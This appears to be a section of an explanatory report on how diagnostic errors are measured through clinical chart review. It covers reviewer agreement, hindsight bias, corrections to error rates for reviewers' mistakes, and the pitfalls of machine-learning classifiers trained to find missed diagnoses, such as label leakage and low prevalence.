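Nearly every figure so far depends on a clinician who read a chart and decided whether someone had missed a diagnosis. These judgments underlie the triggers' positive predictive values and the estimate of 12 million outpatient errors a year. Reviewers also make mistakes, and one or two per hundred charts can change some of these figures several-fold.

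### The Safer Dx Instrument

Many of the studies used a version of the Safer Dx Instrument, a form on which reviewers rate statements about a patient's care before giving a verdict. *Accuracy of the Safer Dx Instrument to Identify Diagnostic Errors* (Al-Mutairi, Meyer and colleagues, 2016) introduced the original version, which has eleven such statements about a primary care visit. Three cover whether the history, the physical examination or the test results suggested a diagnosis the clinician did not consider. Others cover whether the clinician ignored warning signs, misread a test or should have ordered more tests, whether the patient gave wrong information, and whether the disease looked unusual. Reviewers then give their verdict by rating a twelfth statement, that there was a diagnostic error, in light of the other eleven.

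Suppose the doctor's note in the invented dizziness case records double vision and veering to the left. A reviewer would agree that the history and examination pointed to another diagnosis, that the doctor ignored warning signs and that he should have ordered more tests, so the verdict is easy. If the note records only inner-ear signs, she would disagree with all three statements. The form is most useful in cases between these two, where it requires her to consider the examination, the tests and the patient's account separately before she decides.

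*Recommendations for using the Revised Safer Dx Instrument* (2019) presented a version of the instrument for all health care settings. According to AHRQ's *Revised Safer Diagnosis (Safer Dx) Instrument* (2022), the developers added a neutral option to the six-point rating scale, removed negative phrasing, and added a statement about test results that nobody followed up. The revised form has twelve guiding statements and a thirteenth for the verdict, each rated from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree).

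As Khan and colleagues describe, the twelve ratings only inform the reviewer's overall impression on the thirteenth and last item, which determines whether the case counts as an error. The ratings are not added into a score, so two reviewers can give identical ratings on the first twelve items and still disagree on the thirteenth. Al-Mutairi and colleagues had proposed a formula for combining the original items, so that a clinic could choose its own cutoff, but the revised form leaves the decision to the reviewer.

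### How accurate the original form was

Al-Mutairi and colleagues tested the original on 389 charts from the VA half of the 2012 study of return visits. The reviewers in that study had found errors in 129 of the charts and none in the other 260. A primary care physician who did not know these verdicts read all 389 and filled in the form. The published percentages correspond to these counts:

| | Earlier reviewers found an error | Earlier reviewers found none | Total |
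|---|---|---|---|
| New reviewer found an error | 91 | 26 | 117 |
| New reviewer found none | 38 | 234 | 272 |
| Total | 129 | 260 | 389 |

The sensitivity was 71 percent, the specificity 90 percent and the positive predictive value 78 percent. The predictive value is high partly because Al-Mutairi and colleagues chose a sample in which a third of the charts contained errors. If one chart in 20 contained errors, it would be about 27 percent.

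A more basic problem is that the test used earlier reviewers' opinions as the standard for correctness. In the 38 charts where they saw an error and the new reviewer did not, we have no independent way to tell who was right. The percentages measure how often one physician with a form reached the same conclusion as two or three physicians without it.

A second physician then used the form on 30 of the charts, 10 with errors and 20 without. Their answers matched those of the form's first user in 25 cases and the earlier verdicts in 22. Answering "no error" every time would have matched the earlier verdicts in 20. This is weak support for the form's accuracy, though 30 charts are too few to settle much.

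Al-Mutairi and colleagues also found that all eleven guiding statements correlated with the final verdict, most strongly the one about whether the initial assessment was appropriate (0.81). But the same physician rated every statement, and a reviewer who has already decided that there was an error will probably rate the other statements to match. The correlations are therefore poor evidence that the statements led to the verdict.

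AHRQ reported in January 2022 that nobody had yet published a validation of the revised form, although versions adapted to conditions such as stroke had given accurate results.

### How often reviewers agree

When researchers have no independent way to confirm that a diagnosis was missed, they can at least check whether two reviewers reach the same verdict. Marx, Hofmann and colleagues did this in *Incidence, contributing factors, and predictors of diagnostic errors in medical inpatients* (2026), using the revised form for 347 patients in five Swiss hospitals. In *Diagnosing diagnostic errors*, Stockwell and Sharek report a figure for reviewer agreement from a study of children admitted to hospital within 14 days of an emergency visit. The table lists these results with those of the other studies.

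| Charts | What the reviewers judged | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Triggered primary care visits, 2012 | Missed opportunity at the index visit | 0.37 |
| Swiss emergency patients | Whether an earlier and a later diagnosis truly differed | 0.40 |
| Swiss medical inpatients | Diagnostic error during the hospital stay | 0.43 |
| Boston medical inpatients | Diagnostic error during the hospital stay | 0.52 |
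| Children admitted after an emergency visit | Diagnostic error, in charts that had passed a first screen | 0.65 |
| Children in intensive care | Diagnostic error | 0.72 |
| VA patients with dizziness or headache, then stroke | Missed stroke at the earlier visit | 0.81 |

Reviewers seem to agree most when the question is narrow. In the VA stroke study, they knew which disease to look for and which visit to examine. In the 2012 study, any disease could have been missed, and the reviewer first had to work out what the patient had. Agreement in the Swiss emergency study was surprisingly low, given that the physicians only compared two diagnoses and did not have to decide whether anyone was at fault. They had also practised on 40 cases and discussed them before the team measured agreement on another 100. A single physician judged each of the remaining 1,064 cases.

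The kappas are not directly comparable, however, because kappa depends on how common errors are. Two reviewers might each have the 71 percent sensitivity and 90 percent specificity from the test of the original form, and make their mistakes independently. Their kappa would be about 0.39 if a third of the charts contained errors, but about 0.16 if one in 20 did. In the study of admitted children, an initial screen reduced 1,915 flagged charts to 453, of which 94 contained likely errors. The screen probably raised the kappa by removing so many charts without errors.

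Some researchers therefore prefer a different coefficient, Gwet's AC1. Marx and colleagues report both coefficients for reviewers who agreed on 299 of 347 charts (86 percent). Kappa was 0.43, usually called moderate, and AC1 was 0.84, usually called almost perfect. The two differ because they correct for different amounts of chance agreement, which the published values imply was about 76 percent for kappa and roughly 14 percent for AC1.

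Kappa is the better measure here of how well the reviewers agreed on errors. Of the 299 agreements, 279 were charts in which both reviewers saw no error. They both saw an error in only 18 charts and disagreed about 48. A high AC1 mostly reflects how easily reviewers agree that there was no error in an uneventful hospital stay.

### What happens to the disputed charts

In the 2012 study, two reviewers disagreed about 285 charts. Singh and colleagues sent each one to a third reviewer, who did not know the first two verdicts and found an error in 29.8 percent of the charts, or about 85. The study found 190 errors in all, so nearly half of them were decided by a two-to-one vote.

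Marx and colleagues settled disputes by discussion, with senior internists present. They classed 32 of the 48 disputed charts as errors. (Adding the 18 undisputed errors gives 50 patients, although they report 52.) The two reviewers had therefore initially disagreed on most of the errors in this study.

Third readers in the American study ruled "error" in 30 percent of disputes, while the Swiss reviewers, who settled disputes by discussion, ruled "error" in 67 percent. At the American rate, the Swiss study's overall error rate would have been about 9 percent instead of 15. The two studies used different charts, so the difference may come from the cases rather than the procedure. But the way disagreements are resolved could plausibly change the result by that much, so it deserves more attention than it usually gets in a methods section.

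Part of the disagreement is about how quickly a doctor should reach a diagnosis. One of the Swiss patients came to hospital after two weeks of worsening confusion. The next morning, during physiotherapy, the patient twice froze and twitched. Over the next few days, the doctors repeated a brain scan and tested the spinal fluid, but neither explained the symptoms. They then recorded the brain's electrical activity, found signs of epilepsy, and started a drug that worked quickly. Marx and colleagues classed this as a delayed diagnosis. That seems fair, but the form has no standard for how many days are too many. Khan and colleagues call for such standards for conditions that doctors often diagnose late.

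### Judging a visit after learning the outcome

Reviewers usually know how the case ended, and experiments suggest that this makes them harsher. In *Is bias in the eye of the beholder?* (2017), Zwaan, Monteiro and colleagues gave 37 physicians eight written cases and a list of cognitive biases, such as settling on a diagnosis too early, and asked them to mark which ones they saw in the doctor's reasoning. The ending implied that the diagnosis was right in half of the cases and wrong in the other half. The physicians reported an average of 1.75 biases when the diagnosis seemed right and 3.45 when it seemed wrong.

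The experiment tested whether physicians can recognise biases, and they could not agree on the biases at all. *Identification of diagnostic discrepancies as a quality assurance measure in emergency medicine* cites the experiment's kappas as if they measured agreement about whether an error had occurred, but the experiment did not test that.

A second experiment is closer to what chart reviewers do. In *Does Knowledge of Clinical Case Outcome Influence Supervisor Evaluation*, 62 Dutch supervisors of trainee GPs scored the diagnostic decisions in six ambiguous cases from 1 to 10. Each case had two versions that differed only in the last sentence, which described either a good or a bad outcome. The average score was 6.26 after a good outcome and 5.25 after a bad one. A score of 5 or below meant the trainee's performance was insufficient, so the one-point difference probably turned some passes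 into failures.

Hindsight bias could be larger when reviewers use real charts. *Using case vignettes*, a study of acute care that also found the bias, points out that a longer record gives a reviewer more places to look for confirmation. A reviewer who knows that the patient had a heart attack can go back to the first heart tracing and find a small irregularity that would have meant little at the time.

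To limit the problem, Singh and colleagues hid the triggers from the reviewers in the 2012 study, did not tell them the study's goals, and did not ask them to assess harm. But the reviewers read records from the months after the visit to check whether the diagnosis had been right, so they would usually have seen the hospital admission anyway.

The order in which reviewers read a chart may also matter. The Swiss inpatient reviewers started with what doctors knew at admission and moved forward in time. The Boston reviewers' instructions, in Dalal's *Final Chart Review Tool* (2024), were to read the whole discharge summary first for an overview, and then the admission notes.

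One of the Boston cases shows how knowing what happened later could affect a reviewer's judgment. A man in his seventies with known heart failure arrived with low blood pressure, swollen legs, cool hands and feet, and blood tests that suggested his heart was struggling. A cardiologist thought his heart was not causing the low blood pressure, and the ward team treated him for an infection. After four days his heart stopped, and he later died in intensive care. The reviewers decided that the team had been late to diagnose heart failure and that the death was "definitely preventable". The signs were in the admission record, and the reviewers may well be right. But a reviewer who had read only as far as the cardiologist's opinion might have been less certain.

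Hindsight bias matters especially for triggers, because a trigger selects charts in which something went wrong later. Most control charts have no bad outcome to influence the reviewer. The bias could therefore account for some of the gap between the 20.9 percent error rate among patients soon admitted to hospital and the 2.1 percent rate among controls, though it is unlikely to explain a tenfold difference.

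### What the notes leave out

Singh and colleagues caution that a note may not accurately reflect what happened during a visit. The original form's statements about the history and examination refer to what the clinician documented. Suppose two doctors each see the dizzy woman and send her home. One asks about double vision, writes down that she has it, and does nothing about it. The other never asks. A reviewer would find clear evidence of an error in the first doctor's note, but nothing suspicious in the second doctor's short note.

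The Boston version of the form adds a statement for this situation, that information gathering was incomplete. A reviewer can agree with it when the note omits an obvious question, even though the doctor may have asked the question and not written down a reassuring answer.

Reviewers can detect a missed finding more easily when someone else recorded it. In the Boston case, a radiologist's report on an overnight X-ray described fluid around the patient's lungs, but the ward team's notes never mentioned it, and comparing the two was enough to reveal the lapse. There is no such second record of a question that a doctor did not ask, or of crackles in the chest that he did not hear. Chart review is therefore likely to find a larger share of errors involving tests than of errors in talking to and examining the patient.

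### Why a vote or a panel doesn't settle the matter

Adding reviewers does help if their mistakes are independent. Take three reviewers who each have a specificity of 90 percent, and count a chart as an error when at least two of them say so. The chance that a chart without an error gets two or more wrong votes is

3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028

so the specificity of the vote is about 97 percent. By the same calculation, an individual sensitivity of 71 percent rises to about 80 percent.

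But reviewers of the same chart are unlikely to make independent mistakes, because they all read the same incomplete note and all know that the patient had a stroke. If the doctor tested her balance and forgot to record it, three reviewers can all wrongly conclude that he didn't test it. Voting removes mistakes that come from one reviewer's carelessness or odd opinion, but not those that come from the record or from knowing the outcome.

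Expert panels have the same limits, and discussion adds another. Reviewers may be persuaded by a good argument or by the seniority of the person making it, and the final label does not show which. Panels are still useful because a specialist can correct a plain misunderstanding about a disease. *Accuracy and Usability of Emergency Department Diagnostic Codes* is more careful than most studies about what reviewers can establish. It reports agreement between its raters but does not treat their judgements as validated, because most cases have no established gold standard for a correct diagnosis.

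### Correcting an error rate for reviewers' mistakes

If we knew how often reviewers were wrong, we could correct for it. Suppose that a proportion *t* of charts contain an error. Reviewers find some of these, and they also report errors in some charts that have none:

observed rate = *t* × sensitivity + (1 − *t*) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for *t* gives

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

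Epidemiologists use the same correction for screening tests. As an illustration, assume that the reviewers in the 2012 study had a sensitivity of 70 percent and a specificity of 98 percent. These two values are made up for the example and do not come from the study. For the control charts, where the observed rate was 13/614 or 2.12 percent, the corrected rate is

(0.0212 + 0.98 − 1) / (0.70 + 0.98 − 1) ≈ 0.0017

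or about 0.17 percent. Applying the formula to each group and multiplying by the number of visits gives the following totals.

| Group | Observed rate | Corrected rate | Errors before correction | Errors after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger 1 | 20.9% | 27.8% | 227 | 302 |
| Trigger 2 | 5.4% | 5.0% | 795 | 735 |
| Controls | 2.1% | 0.17% | 4,104 | 334 |
| Total | | | 5,126 | about 1,370 |

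The total falls by almost three-quarters. About 76 percent of all errors would now be in visits that one of the two triggers flagged, instead of 20 percent. The rest of the original calculation then gives a national figure of a little over 3 million adults a year, instead of 12 million.

The correction changes the control rate so much because errors are rare among the controls. If none of the 614 control charts contained an error, reviewers with a specificity of 98 percent would still report errors in about 12. They reported 13, so almost the entire control rate could be false alarms. True errors are common among the Trigger 1 charts, so the same false-alarm rate matters little there, and the correction raises the estimate to allow for errors that the reviewers missed.

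The result depends heavily on the assumed specificity. With the sensitivity still at 70 percent:

| Assumed specificity | Estimated errors | Share in unflagged visits |
|---|---|---|
| 98% | 1,370 | 24% |
| 99% | 4,390 | 71% |
| 100% | 7,320 | 80% |

Changing the assumed sensitivity alters the total but not the share, because it divides all three groups by the same number.

The reviewers found errors in only 2.1 percent of control charts, which rules out a false-positive rate much higher than that. Correcting the control rate with the 71 percent sensitivity and 90 percent specificity from the test of the original form gives about −13 percent, which is impossible. One likely reason for the mismatch is that the test used a single reviewer, while the 2012 study required two to agree. The test's charts also included many flagged ones, which are probably harder to judge.

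The formula also assumes that reviewers are equally accurate in every group. Hindsight bias makes that doubtful, since it should cause more false alarms among patients who were later admitted to hospital than among controls. If specificity in the controls was 99.5 percent, the controls alone would contain about 4,500 errors, slightly more than the original estimate. The correction therefore makes the 12 million figure much less certain than its sampling error suggests, but does not justify replacing it with 3 million. The estimate depends on whether reviewers wrongly find an error in zero, one or two of every hundred sound charts.

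To estimate a specificity near 98 percent for chart reviewers to within half a percentage point, researchers would need about 3,000 charts without errors. They would have to confirm that the charts were error-free by some method other than chart review.

### Making the labels more informative

Hindsight bias is the easiest of these problems to reduce. A reviewer could first read the record only up to when the patient left, list the diagnoses and tests she would have considered, and rate the doctor's assessment. She would then read the rest and rate it again. The difference between the two ratings would roughly measure how much the outcome had swayed her. The set should also include charts with good outcomes, cut off at the same point, so that she can't infer a bad outcome from a chart's selection.

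Reviewers need the second reading because they usually can't tell from the first record alone that the diagnosis was wrong. They also need it to complete the existing form, because at least four of the original statements refer to the final diagnosis. One, for example, is about whether the doctor's list of possibilities included it. A two-stage review would therefore need a separate, shorter form for the first stage and would take more of the reviewers' time.

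Graded labels would preserve the reviewers' doubts. Al-Mutairi and colleagues chose a six-point scale to allow for grey areas, then split it in the middle to compare the ratings with the earlier yes-or-no verdicts. Marx and colleagues treated ratings of 3 and 4 as "unsure" but resolved every such case before counting. The English study of general practice came closer to reporting the doubt by classifying missed opportunities as possible, likely or certain. Under its protocol, reviewers recorded how confident they were in each finding. If studies published the number of cases at each level, readers could count only the clear errors or apply the same cutoff when comparing two studies. However, a rating of 5 out of 7 is not a probability, and another reviewer might rate the same case 4.

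Keeping each reviewer's original verdict takes almost no extra work, since the study has already collected it. In the Swiss inpatient study, 5 percent of patients had an error that both reviewers recognised independently. If every disputed chart counted as an error, the rate would be 19 percent. The published rate was 15 percent. From the range of 5 to 19 percent, a hospital can see how much its error rate depends on how disagreements are resolved. With several independent verdicts on each chart, statisticians can also estimate how accurate individual reviewers are without knowing which charts truly contain errors, although the usual methods assume that the reviewers' mistakes are unrelated.

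Later evidence can sometimes replace opinion about which disease the patient had, though it exists for only some patients. A burst appendix found during an operation, for example, is far better evidence than a reviewer's guess from the notes. Under the Boston instructions, reviewers of uncertain cases were to consult records of later clinic visits, readmissions, operations and, where one existed, the autopsy.

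Even when a later finding confirms the disease, a reviewer still has to rely on the note from the earlier visit to judge whether the doctor should have suspected it then.

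## Machine-learning classifiers trained to find past errors

Once clinicians have read a few hundred flagged charts, researchers can use their verdicts as labels to train a machine-learning classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples how to sort new ones. If the classifier matches their verdicts closely enough, clinicians need to read only the charts it selects. Published positive predictive values for these classifiers range from 0 to 100 percent, and much of that variation comes from differences in how researchers built their test sets.

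### Two classifiers for Veterans Affairs charts

Zimolzak and colleagues first ran two triggers on VA emergency visits from 2016 to 2020. One selected patients with risk factors for stroke who went home after a visit for dizziness or vertigo, then were admitted to hospital within 30 days with a stroke or a temporary blockage of blood flow to the brain. The other was the abdominal pain rule, with the later admission required within 10 days. Clinicians read a random sample of the flagged charts and decided whether each contained a missed opportunity. The team kept only the charts with clear evidence either way, 82 for dizziness and 104 for abdominal pain.

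For each chart, the team extracted about 150 variables from the searchable parts of the record, such as age, laboratory values, vital signs, orders and the time of the visit. They did not use the free-text notes. They then tested each variable separately and dropped those with little association with the reviewers' verdict.

Zimolzak and colleagues tried two kinds of model, logistic regression and random forests. Logistic regression multiplies each variable by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability. A random forest combines the predictions of many decision trees, each built from a different random sample of charts and variables. Each tree is a series of questions about the patient, such as whether her heart rate was above 100 or whether anyone ordered a brain scan, and the answers lead to a prediction. They limited the depth of the trees to make them less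 likely to fit details peculiar to individual charts.

The random forest did best for dizziness. The table gives the best result for each trigger.

| | Dizziness | Abdominal pain |
|---|---|---|
| Charts with an error | 39 of 82 | 31 of 104 |
| Positive predictive value, trigger alone | 48% | 30% |
| Errors that the classifier flagged | 36 of 39 | 26 of 31 |
| Error-free charts that it flagged | 3 of 43 | 2 of 73 |
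| Positive predictive value, with classifier | 92% | 93% |

Someone who read only the charts the classifiers flagged would read 67 instead of 186 and find 62 of the 70 errors.

The classifiers can only sort charts that a trigger has already flagged. The team tried machine learning partly because experts write triggers from their own assumptions and may overlook some signs of error. But a model trained only on flagged charts has no examples of the errors that the trigger missed, so it can't correct for those oversights. A classifier also wouldn't save much work for dizziness, because the dizziness trigger flagged only 203 visits in five years across the whole VA. At 15 minutes a chart, one person could read all of them in less than two weeks.

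### Testing on charts the model has already seen

A model can do well on the charts it learned from and badly on new ones, so researchers normally set some charts aside for testing. Zimolzak and colleagues did this, but they had so few charts that they published predictive values for the training and test charts combined. These values are therefore likely to be too high, and the combined counts don't show by how much.

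To see how large the problem could be, suppose 30 percent of the charts were in the test set and the models made no mistakes on the training charts. All the mistakes in the table above would then come from the test charts. For dizziness, the model would have found 9 of the 12 test charts with errors and falsely flagged 3 others. For abdominal pain, it would have found 4 of 9 and falsely flagged 2 others.

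| | Published, all charts | Test charts only, if every mistake was there |
|---|---|---|
| Dizziness, positive predictive value | 92% | 75% |
| Dizziness, sensitivity | 92% | 75% |
| Abdominal pain, positive predictive value | 93% | 67% |
| Abdominal pain, sensitivity | 84% | 44% |

This is a pessimistic case, since shallow trees probably made some mistakes on the training charts too. But the published counts are consistent with both a useful classifier for abdominal pain and one that misses more than half of the errors in new charts.

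The number of variables adds to the doubt. If none of the 148 variables for dizziness were related to diagnostic errors, about 15 would still pass the team's test (p below 0.10) by chance. A model can use such variables to fit its training charts, but they won't help with new ones. If the team chose the variables using all 82 charts, even the test results would be somewhat too good, because the test charts would have influenced which variables the model used.

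The restriction to clear-cut charts also makes the task easier. The VA study of six triggers, from the same research group, included 100 reviewed charts for its stroke rule and 120 for its abdominal pain rule. If these were the same reviews, about one chart in six was left out of the classifier study. A health system using a classifier can't leave out the doubtful charts, because it doesn't know which ones they are until someone has read them.

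### Using information from the later admission

Zimolzak and colleagues used variables from the hospital stay as well as the first emergency visit, to imitate a reviewer who reads the whole record afterwards. The classifier, like the triggers, therefore could not have warned the doctor at the first visit.

*Why do probabilistic clinical models fail to transport between sites* defines an information leak as information in the training data that would not be present when someone uses the model. By this definition, the later admission is not a leak in a retrospective search, because it is already in the record. It would be a leak if a hospital cited the same 92 percent as evidence for a bedside warning.

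Researchers make this mistake fairly often. Ramadan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnostic Codes in AI Prediction Models and Label Leakage*, found that 40.2 percent of published models for predicting outcomes of a hospital stay used diagnosis codes from the same stay, which hospitals finalise only after discharge. When they trained their own models to predict death in hospital from such codes, the most important codes included those for brain death and palliative care. The models were very accurate, but the codes would have arrived too late to be useful.

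Later information can bias a model even in a retrospective search. Reviewers tend to judge a visit more harshly when they know that the patient did badly. A model given data on how ill the patient was on returning could learn to reproduce this hindsight bias, and it would then agree with the reviewers more often without being any better at detecting errors. Training a second model on the first visit alone would show how much the later data contributed, though a drop in performance could also mean that the later data contained real evidence.

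### Why predictive values fall when errors are rare

Nearly half of the dizziness charts contained an error. Most collections of records contain far fewer, which lowers a classifier's positive predictive value just as it lowers a trigger's:

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) / [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

Take a classifier with a sensitivity and a specificity of 90 percent, and run it on 1,000 charts.

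| Prevalence | Errors flagged | Error-free charts flagged | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 450 | 50 | 90% |
| 5% | 45 | 95 | 32% |
| 2% | 18 | 98 | 16% |

The classifier is equally accurate in all three rows. At 2 percent prevalence, 980 charts are error-free, and the classifier wrongly flags one in ten of them, which produces 98 false alarms compared with the 18 errors it correctly flags.

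This calculation is easier with odds. A flag multiplies the odds of an error by sensitivity / (1 − specificity), which is 0.9 / 0.1 = 9 for this classifier. At 2 percent prevalence, the odds are 2 to 98 before the flag and 18 to 98 after it.

The published counts for Zimolzak's dizziness classifier imply that a positive result multiplies the odds of an error by about 13. *Epidemiology of diagnostic errors in pediatric emergency departments using electronic triggers* found errors in 2.6 percent of flagged records. A classifier that performed equally well on those paediatric records would have a positive predictive value of 26 percent, compared with 92 percent for the dizziness classifier.

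A classifier could still save a lot of reading. The VA's trigger for unexpected emergency returns flagged 116,785 visits, with a yield of 11 percent. A classifier as accurate as the dizziness model appears to be would cut these to about 19,000 charts, 62 percent of which would contain an error. One person could read those in a little over two years, instead of the 14 needed for all the flagged visits. Zimolzak and colleagues did not train a classifier for that trigger, and broad triggers are probably harder for a model because their errors involve so many different diseases.

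*Incorporating Machine Learning Driven Factors in the Design of Electronic-triggers to Detect* describes six kinds of model trained on data from 124,053 visits to an academic emergency department. The researchers balanced the positive and negative cases in the training data, a common practice because a model trained on very few positives may learn to classify every case as negative. They then tested the models on balanced data and on data that kept its natural imbalance.

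| Measure | Balanced test sets | Imbalanced test sets |
|---|---|---|
| Positive predictive value | 0.82–1.00 | 0.00–0.16 |
| Accuracy | 0.80–0.97 | 0.72–0.95 |
| F1 score | 0.79–0.97 | 0.00–0.23 |

Accuracy, the share of all cases that a model classifies correctly, hardly fell. Like negative predictive value, it is misleading when positive cases are rare, because a model that never flags anyone still scores highly. The F1 score fell along with positive predictive value, because it combines that value with sensitivity and ignores the negative cases that a model correctly leaves unflagged.

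Lower prevalence explains most of this fall, but perhaps not all of it. A positive predictive value of 0.82 on balanced data means that a positive result multiplies the odds of an error by about 4.6. At 5 percent prevalence, the predictive value should then be about 19 percent, but the best model reached only 16 percent. Positive cases may have been rarer than 5 percent in the imbalanced sets, or the results on balanced data may have overstated the models' performance.

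The perfect score of 1.00 is particularly suspect. A model that never raises a false flag would keep a positive predictive value of 100 percent at any prevalence, and no model came close. Small test sets could explain the perfect score. If a balanced set had only ten error-free charts, a model that wrongly flags 5 percent of such charts would still raise no false flags about 60 percent of the time.

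The researchers concluded that machine learning "slightly improves" the identification of errors. The triggers alone had positive predictive values of 5.2 to 8.2 percent, so a reviewer had to read between 12 and 19 charts to find one error. With the model that had the highest predictive value, 16 percent, a reviewer would read about six. But if that model also had the highest F1 score, it found only about 40 percent of the errors.

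### Learning from trigger status instead of reviewed errors

A model needs many labelled examples, and reviewed errors are scarce. Mahajan and colleagues report that clinicians screened 462 flagged and 251 unflagged charts from the same 124,053 visits, read 217 of these charts in detail and found 32 errors, all in flagged charts. If researchers set aside a third of the errors for testing, a model has about 21 to learn from, spread over three triggers and many diseases.

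The unflagged charts can't supply many more. Mahajan and colleagues report a negative predictive value of 100 percent for the triggers, because detailed reviews of 34 unflagged charts found no errors. Even if we count all 251 screened charts as error-free, the upper 95 percent confidence limit on the error rate is about 1.2 percent. The 118,262 unflagged visits could therefore contain as many as 1,400 errors, compared with about 370 in the flagged visits.

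The alternative is to use the trigger as the label, which gives 5,791 positive examples in this dataset without anyone reading a chart. *Monitoring Diagnostic Safety Risks in Emergency Departments* (Enayati, Sir and colleagues, 2021) describes a plan of this kind for four emergency departments. The researchers would match each flagged visit with an unflagged one and use machine learning to look for differences between the two groups, such as crowding, staff workload or the patient's other illnesses. Clinicians would review only a sample, to check whether errors were more common in the flagged group.

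A model trained this way learns to predict which patients will come back and be admitted, move to intensive care or die. Most of these patients do so for reasons other than a missed diagnosis. A model that predicted the return trigger perfectly would flag the same visits as the trigger, and only 5.2 percent of them would contain an error.

It would also be a poor way to discover what causes errors. Suppose that crowding doubles the number of missed diagnoses that lead to a return visit but has no effect on other returns. Out of 1,000 returns, 52 involve an error, so doubling the errors raises the total to 1,052. The model would have to detect the doubling from a 5 percent increase in returns. Old age or chronic illness could easily double the number of returns even if every diagnosis were correct.

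Enayati's plan pairs visits one to one, which balances the data and removes differences in age that have nothing to do with diagnosis. But it also matches visits on the clinician, the reason for the visit, and the date and time of arrival. Two patients who arrive at about the same time find the department equally crowded, so comparing them can reveal little about crowding. Because the paired patients also came for the same reason, the comparison cannot show that vague complaints are risky, which Mahajan and colleagues found when they looked at reviewed errors.

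Another problem arises if the model's variables include any of the events that set off the trigger. *Label leakage unmasked* describes this in autism screening, where researchers labelled people by their score on a questionnaire and then used the answers to the same questionnaire as the model's inputs, so the model reconstructed the scoring rule. Similarly, a model whose variables include transfer to intensive care on the first day will relearn the trigger for transfers to intensive care, and its near-perfect score will not be evidence that it can find diagnostic errors.

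In the study of six models, researchers compared models trained on trigger status with models trained on clinicians' verdicts. The comparison revealed additional important factors, which is some evidence that the two labels are not interchangeable. The abstract does not specify which labels the published performance ranges refer to. This matters because a predictive value of 16 percent would be much less useful for trigger status than for actual errors.

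Trigger status may still be useful for initial training. A model could learn general patterns of illness from thousands of flagged visits, and researchers could then adjust it using some of the few reviewed charts. They would have to test it on reviewed charts not used in either stage.

### Counting words in clinical notes

Reviewers find many of the facts they rely on in the notes, which the VA classifiers did not use. *Evaluation of a Natural Language Processing Approach to Identify Diagnostic Errors* (Tabaie, 2024) used 20,848 notes on 1,704 patients from a group of ten US hospitals. The labels came from case reviews that the hospitals had already done for their own safety programme. Reviewers had recorded at least one diagnostic error for 126 patients, or 7.4 percent.

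The method treats a patient's notes as a bag of words, which means it ignores word order. A word scores higher the more often it appears in the notes and lower the more other notes contain it, so "abscess" counts for more than "patient". The team removed words that appeared in more than 95 percent or fewer than 5 percent of the notes. Of the 2,227 words left, they kept the 250 with the strongest statistical link to errors. They then trained four versions of logistic regression.

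The best version had a sensitivity of 80.2 percent, a specificity of 79.7 percent and a positive predictive value of 24 percent. At these rates, it would have flagged about 421 patients, including 101 of the 126 with errors. A reviewer would read about four flagged records to find an error, compared with 13 or 14 records without the model.

This result is more believable than 92 percent, partly because the team tested the model at the prevalence found in its case reviews. They also used five-fold cross-validation, in which the program trains on four-fifths of the patients, tests on the remaining fifth, and repeats this until it has tested every patient once. However, the team appears to have chosen the 250 words before dividing up the patients. About 110 of the 2,227 words would have passed the statistical test by chance, and if the team used the test patients' records to choose the 250,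 the results are somewhat inflated.

The words are hard to interpret. Those most strongly associated with an error were "abscess", "ascend", "abnormality", "scant", "pair" and "prefer". "Abscess" makes sense because an abscess is easy to miss, but the notes covered the whole hospital stay, and doctors may have written the word only when they finally found one. In that case, the model was again using information from after the error. There is no obvious medical reason for "pair" or "prefer". No note contained the terms "misdiagnosis", "missed diagnosis" or "diagnostic error".

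Tabaie's results also include an example of a misleading performance measure. The simplest of the four models was useless because it flagged every patient, yet it had the highest area under the precision-recall curve (0.537, against 0.491 for the best model). This curve plots positive predictive value against sensitivity. A model that flags everyone has only one real point on the curve, here at a positive predictive value of 7.4 percent. Software that draws a straight line from that point to an artificial starting point at 100 percent gets an area of (1 + 0.074) / 2, or 0.537.

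Because the programme grew out of reviews of deaths, more than half of the reviewed patients had died, so they were not typical of the hospitals' patients. The reviewers may also have missed some diagnostic errors, because they chose from a list of general safety problems instead of using a form designed for such errors. Tabaie recommends reviewing the charts again to get better labels. Tabaie, Tran and colleagues later used reports of safety incidents to look for patterns in cardiovascular errors (*Applying machine learning and natural language processing to patient safety event reports*, 2026).

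### Disagreement between the doctor's diagnosis and a prediction

*Automating detection of diagnostic error of infectious diseases using machine learning* avoids the shortage of labelled errors by not training on errors at all. The researchers trained one model to predict which infection, if any, doctors would record for a patient, and another to predict whether the patient would die within 30 days. A visit becomes suspicious if the recorded diagnosis differs from the predicted one and the patient's risk of death has gone up. For each infection, the score is

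diagnostic deviation = (d − d̂) × max(m̂ − m, 0)

Here d is 1 if doctors recorded the infection and 0 if they did not, and d̂ is the model's probability for it. The patient's risk of death was m before the visit, judging by earlier illnesses, and m̂ according to the model. (The article prints the second difference as m − m̂, but its text explains that only increases in risk should count, as they do here.)

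Suppose a patient has no pneumonia code, but the model gives pneumonia a probability of 0.8 and raises its estimate of the risk of death from 5 to 25 percent. The score is (0 − 0.8) × 0.20 = −0.16. It is negative because the model predicted a diagnosis that doctors did not record. If the estimated risk had stayed at 5 percent, the score would be zero. The score includes the change in risk because doctors are often less exact about a diagnosis when little depends on it.

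The researchers used 6.5 million visits to 104 VA medical centres, with data from the first 24 hours of each visit, including any hospital admission. Their test set of 1.2 million visits included five centres whose data were not used to train the models. The infection model found 53.1 percent of the recorded pneumonias, and 77.6 percent of its pneumonia predictions matched a recorded diagnosis. That is a reasonable performance, but the model's predictions still differed from the doctors' pneumonia diagnoses in about 27,000 of the test visits. The method works only if a useful share of these mismatches are the doctors' mistakes and not the model's.

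Three infectious disease specialists reviewed 130 visits. Half had the highest scores for pneumonia, and the researchers chose the other half at random. The specialists rated two statements from 1 to 7. The first was that the final diagnosis was not simply an evolution of the initial diagnosis, and the second was that the patient had suffered or risked significant harm that a correct and timely diagnosis could generally have prevented. The correlation between the score and the ratings was 0.358 for the first statement and 0.247 for the second, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means that the score and the ratings put the visits in the same order.

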